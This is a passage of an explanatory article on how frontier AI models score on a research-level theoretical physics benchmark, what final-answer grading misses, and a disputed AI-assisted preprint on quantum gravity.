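|---|---|---|---|
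| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 |

Five of the problems were about scattering amplitudes. Astra solved all five when it could search the web, and Opus missed one because of a wrong conclusion about how fast an infinite series converges.

Small differences in the table mean little because there was only one run. GLM did better without web access mainly because it made an early sign error on the track with web access, and the error carried through a set of linked problems.

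The scores without web search are relevant to another argument from March, about whether GPT-5.2 Pro had absorbed the graviton solution in training. Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorized large parts of the physics literature, because the models could reproduce detailed formulas without looking them up. But the answers to these problems were not in the literature, so a model that has memorized the published methods can still get a new result. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems, so a few answers could have leaked, but that is unlikely to account for 49 of them.

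Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, which uses known techniques to extend an existing result. The graviton derivation was partly work of this kind, although it was larger than a day's calculation and had to end in a proof. Some of the mistakes also look similar. Gemini and GLM got the Page time wrong because they used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, much as GPT-5.2 Pro squared the gluon prefactor when the graviton prefactor needed a cube.

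### From 60% to 98%

Three different scores have been reported for this test. In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, Kagan-Kans (2026) reports that leading models solved about 60% of the problems in preliminary results Raju presented in September. When the full set was ready, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90%.

The organizers then showed Astra the human solutions to the problems it had apparently failed and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra's responses placed the mistakes in the human solutions. The contributors rechecked their work and found subtle errors, and each corrected answer matched Astra's. This raised Astra's score from nearly 90% to 49 out of 50, which implies about five corrections.

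The procedure could only help Astra, because nobody asked it to look for errors in solutions that already agreed with its own. This probably makes little difference, since two separate calculations that produce the same long number are unlikely to both be wrong, except perhaps where a contributor had used a similar model to get the answer. And the specialists who made the errors, including Andreas Karch, a theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, conceded them.

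The problem that Astra failed gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it. The intended solution relies on a play on words in the question, and no other model solved the problem either.

Models had improved quickly to get this far. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reported that models left its research-level problems "mostly unsolved". Shortly afterwards, ChatGPT "fumbled" Guevara's gluon expression, so Strominger's bad experience was typical of the time. Raju got the idea for his test in about May 2026, when a leading model failed a problem he had solved but never published, though it did better than he expected. One failure is weak evidence, but it suggests that two months after the graviton paper a good model might still have needed help with this kind of calculation.

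The results also make it easier to accept Lupsasca's podcast claim that AI was "superhuman, at least on certain tasks," which rested on a single formula in the spring. Chandra and colleagues now think some models may have surpassed the best human researchers at concrete calculations. They know of no physicist who could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems.

### What an answer key leaves out

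A test like this can't measure whether a model chooses good problems, because someone has to choose the problem before anyone can mark an answer. Chandra and colleagues point out that a concrete calculation comes late in research. Physicists first need a theory, then a question worth asking about it, and then a way to turn that question into a calculation.

Most of this had happened before the published graviton chat began, and the second message specified what had to change for gravity. Another benchmark, *PHYRD* (2026), includes 43 problems in which a model must extend published physics to new conditions. This takes more than reproducing a known derivation, but the question again states what has changed, so the model doesn't have to decide which change would be interesting.

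Another drawback of marking only the final number is that, according to *PHYRD*, numerical agreement alone doesn't establish that an analytical argument is valid. For a result like the graviton formula, which covers any number of particles, the proof matters as much as the values.

Chandra and colleagues found that current agents are not good at changing direction, such as by replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier, equally interesting one. In the graviton chat, for example, GPT-5.2 Pro looked for the decay region only after a person told it to.

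They also say that agents asked for new problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting, though they couldn't quantify this impression. Schwartz, the Harvard physicist who supervised Claude's earlier calculations, had a similar experience. His guest post for Anthropic, *Claude-shaped science* (2026), describes a toolkit for exact calculations that he built after letting Claude look for problems that suited it. Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. Many were technically correct but scientifically unremarkable, so Schwartz worked with experts in those fields to steer the project towards questions they cared about.

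His experience bears on von Hippel's question in March about whether a model can usefully carry ideas between fields whose researchers don't talk to each other. Claude could make the connections, but someone who knew the other field had to judge which were worth pursuing.

### What is left for theorists

Kagan-Kans interviewed Raju and six other theorists in the autumn. All seven said AI was beginning to transform their work. Raju told him that physicists had "kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do", and that there would be no second version of the test. He said one can still give a model open research questions, "but that's not an evaluation."

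The others mostly described uses like the gluon and graviton work, in which a person knows what to calculate and a model does much of the calculating. Juan Maldacena, one of the best-known theorists in the field, uses OpenAI's models to search the literature and to do calculations that "in the past were maybe too long". Kagan-Kans adds that Witten, whose 2003 remark pointed to the half-collinear regime, has credited Claude Opus in recent papers.

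Other physicists have also worked this way. In February, Arkani-Hamed hoped for a tool that recognizes simple formulas. By the summer, he and Zihan Zhou had found a simple formula for a geometric object connected with water waves, with help from Claude. Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam* reports that Claude helped Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi solve a mathematical problem they had been unable to solve for ten years. In Strominger's account of the gluon paper, a model also helped experts who were stuck, but Parisi and Zamponi had been stuck for much longer.

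On Hacker News in March, a former theorist predicted that physicists would spend less time calculating and more time checking what AI produced. Karch now also uses AI to check his own work. After Astra found the error in his benchmark solution, he started giving it his old papers, about one a day, and it returns comments on nearly all of them. He keeps AI agents running around the clock. OpenAI gives him a free subscription, and he and Raju both co-wrote *TheoPhysEval*, so their interviews are not independent evidence for its conclusions.

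Chandra and colleagues are more worried about students than about established physicists. Until recently, some of their 50 problems would have made good first projects, which let a beginner learn the methods and get an original result. They think supervisors should no longer assign such problems unless everyone understands that the purpose is to work through them. This fits von Hippel's argument that student projects are mostly training, but the projects lose part of their appeal because the student can no longer expect the answer to be worth much.

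They think the remaining role for people is mostly to judge what to study. They recall the old advice to "shut up and calculate" and suggest that physicists may now need to "stop and think". Kagan-Kans likewise raises the possibility that theorists will return, at least for a while, to a more conceptual way of working. Krys doubted in March that people would stay better than models at choosing questions for long, and nothing in these interviews rules out models catching up. Chandra and colleagues say they are describing current agents, not predicting what later ones will do.

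### A claimed quantum theory of gravity

In November, a preprint by Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, the Stanford physicist whose acknowledgments credit GPT-6 Astra, claimed a quantum version of general relativity with finite amplitudes and a calculation of black-hole entropy. Von Hippel had been sceptical of such claims two months earlier, writing that solving quantum gravity was a question of "which bullets you're willing to bite" rather than technical skill.

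Chandrasekaran uses an approach called canonical quantization, which starts from a classical theory and turns its variables into quantum operators. One difficulty is that the order of operators matters. For a single particle with position x and momentum p, quantum theory requires xp − px = iħ, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The classical expression x²p² can then become either

x p² x  or  ½ ( x²p² + p²x² )

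and the two differ by ħ². In this example the difference is only a constant, but in more complicated cases it can depend on x and change the physics. The classical theory doesn't determine which version is right.

Gravity adds another difficulty. General relativity includes constraints, which are equations that the fields must satisfy at every moment. If we impose them as quantum equations, one of them makes the total energy operator give zero on every allowed state. That operator also makes states change with time, so the allowed states seem not to change at all.

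Chandrasekaran avoids much of this by solving the constraints in the classical theory first and quantizing what is left. The calculation uses null cones, the surfaces that light sweeps out from a point, where the constraints become ordinary differential equations with exact solutions. Oppenheim thinks this classical part is sound. He objects that it can be done in more than one way, that the quantum theory will almost certainly depend on the choice, and that Chandrasekaran doesn't check whether the result agrees with imposing the constraints after quantizing.

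Oppenheim then applies three tests that he thinks any such theory should pass. First, it should have the central symmetry of general relativity, under which the choice of coordinates makes no difference. According to Oppenheim, Chandrasekaran assumes this as an axiom without showing that the axioms are consistent or that any theory satisfies them. Second, the theory should give the right black-hole entropy by counting microscopic states, but the preprint uses an older method that doesn't count any. Third, it should reduce to general relativity when quantum effects are small. Oppenheim says the argument for this uses an energy operator that Chandrasekaran never constructs.

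Oppenheim also asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to canonical quantization and check the preprint against each.

| What the preprint does, according to the agents | Obstacles |
|---|---|
| Solves the obstacle | 1 |
| Sidesteps it | 7 |
| Assumes it away | 6 |
| Doesn't mention it | 7 |

This count is weaker evidence than Oppenheim's three tests because it gives a minor technicality the same weight as a fatal gap, and because he hadn't checked every detail of the agents' work. He acknowledged the irony of using Anthropic's model to referee a paper written with OpenAI's, and published the agents' reports so that others could check them.

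Oppenheim is not a neutral referee, because he is developing a rival theory of gravity. This conflict of interest matters most for his general complaint that canonical quantization "does physics backwards", which would apply equally to people who have worked on it for decades without AI. It matters less for his specific objections. For example, if he has overlooked the energy operator, Chandrasekaran can point to the page where it appears. Travis Wright, an early commenter on Oppenheim's post, agreed with him and called AI very good at producing "things shaped like breakthroughs".

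### Checking a formula and checking a theory

The graviton formula is much easier to judge. Anyone who can multiply can test it on four gravitons, as in the worked example. If it had been wrong, plugging in a few numbers would have revealed the error, whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

The dispute over Chandrasekaran's preprint is about whether the theory exists at all, and a correct calculation inside it wouldn't settle that. Oppenheim notes that mathematicians can use Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and that physics has nothing like it. Lean could in principle check the algebra behind the graviton formula, but not whether a set of axioms describes gravity.

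In *TheoPhysEval*, Astra was nearly perfect on problems where experts had already settled the assumptions and only the answer was missing. The preprint's assumptions are disputed, so those high scores are no reason to trust it.

The graviton paper relies on assumptions such as Feynman's iε rule, but they are explicit enough for other people to vary. Serrani and Skvortsov, for example, varied the iε rule for gluons.
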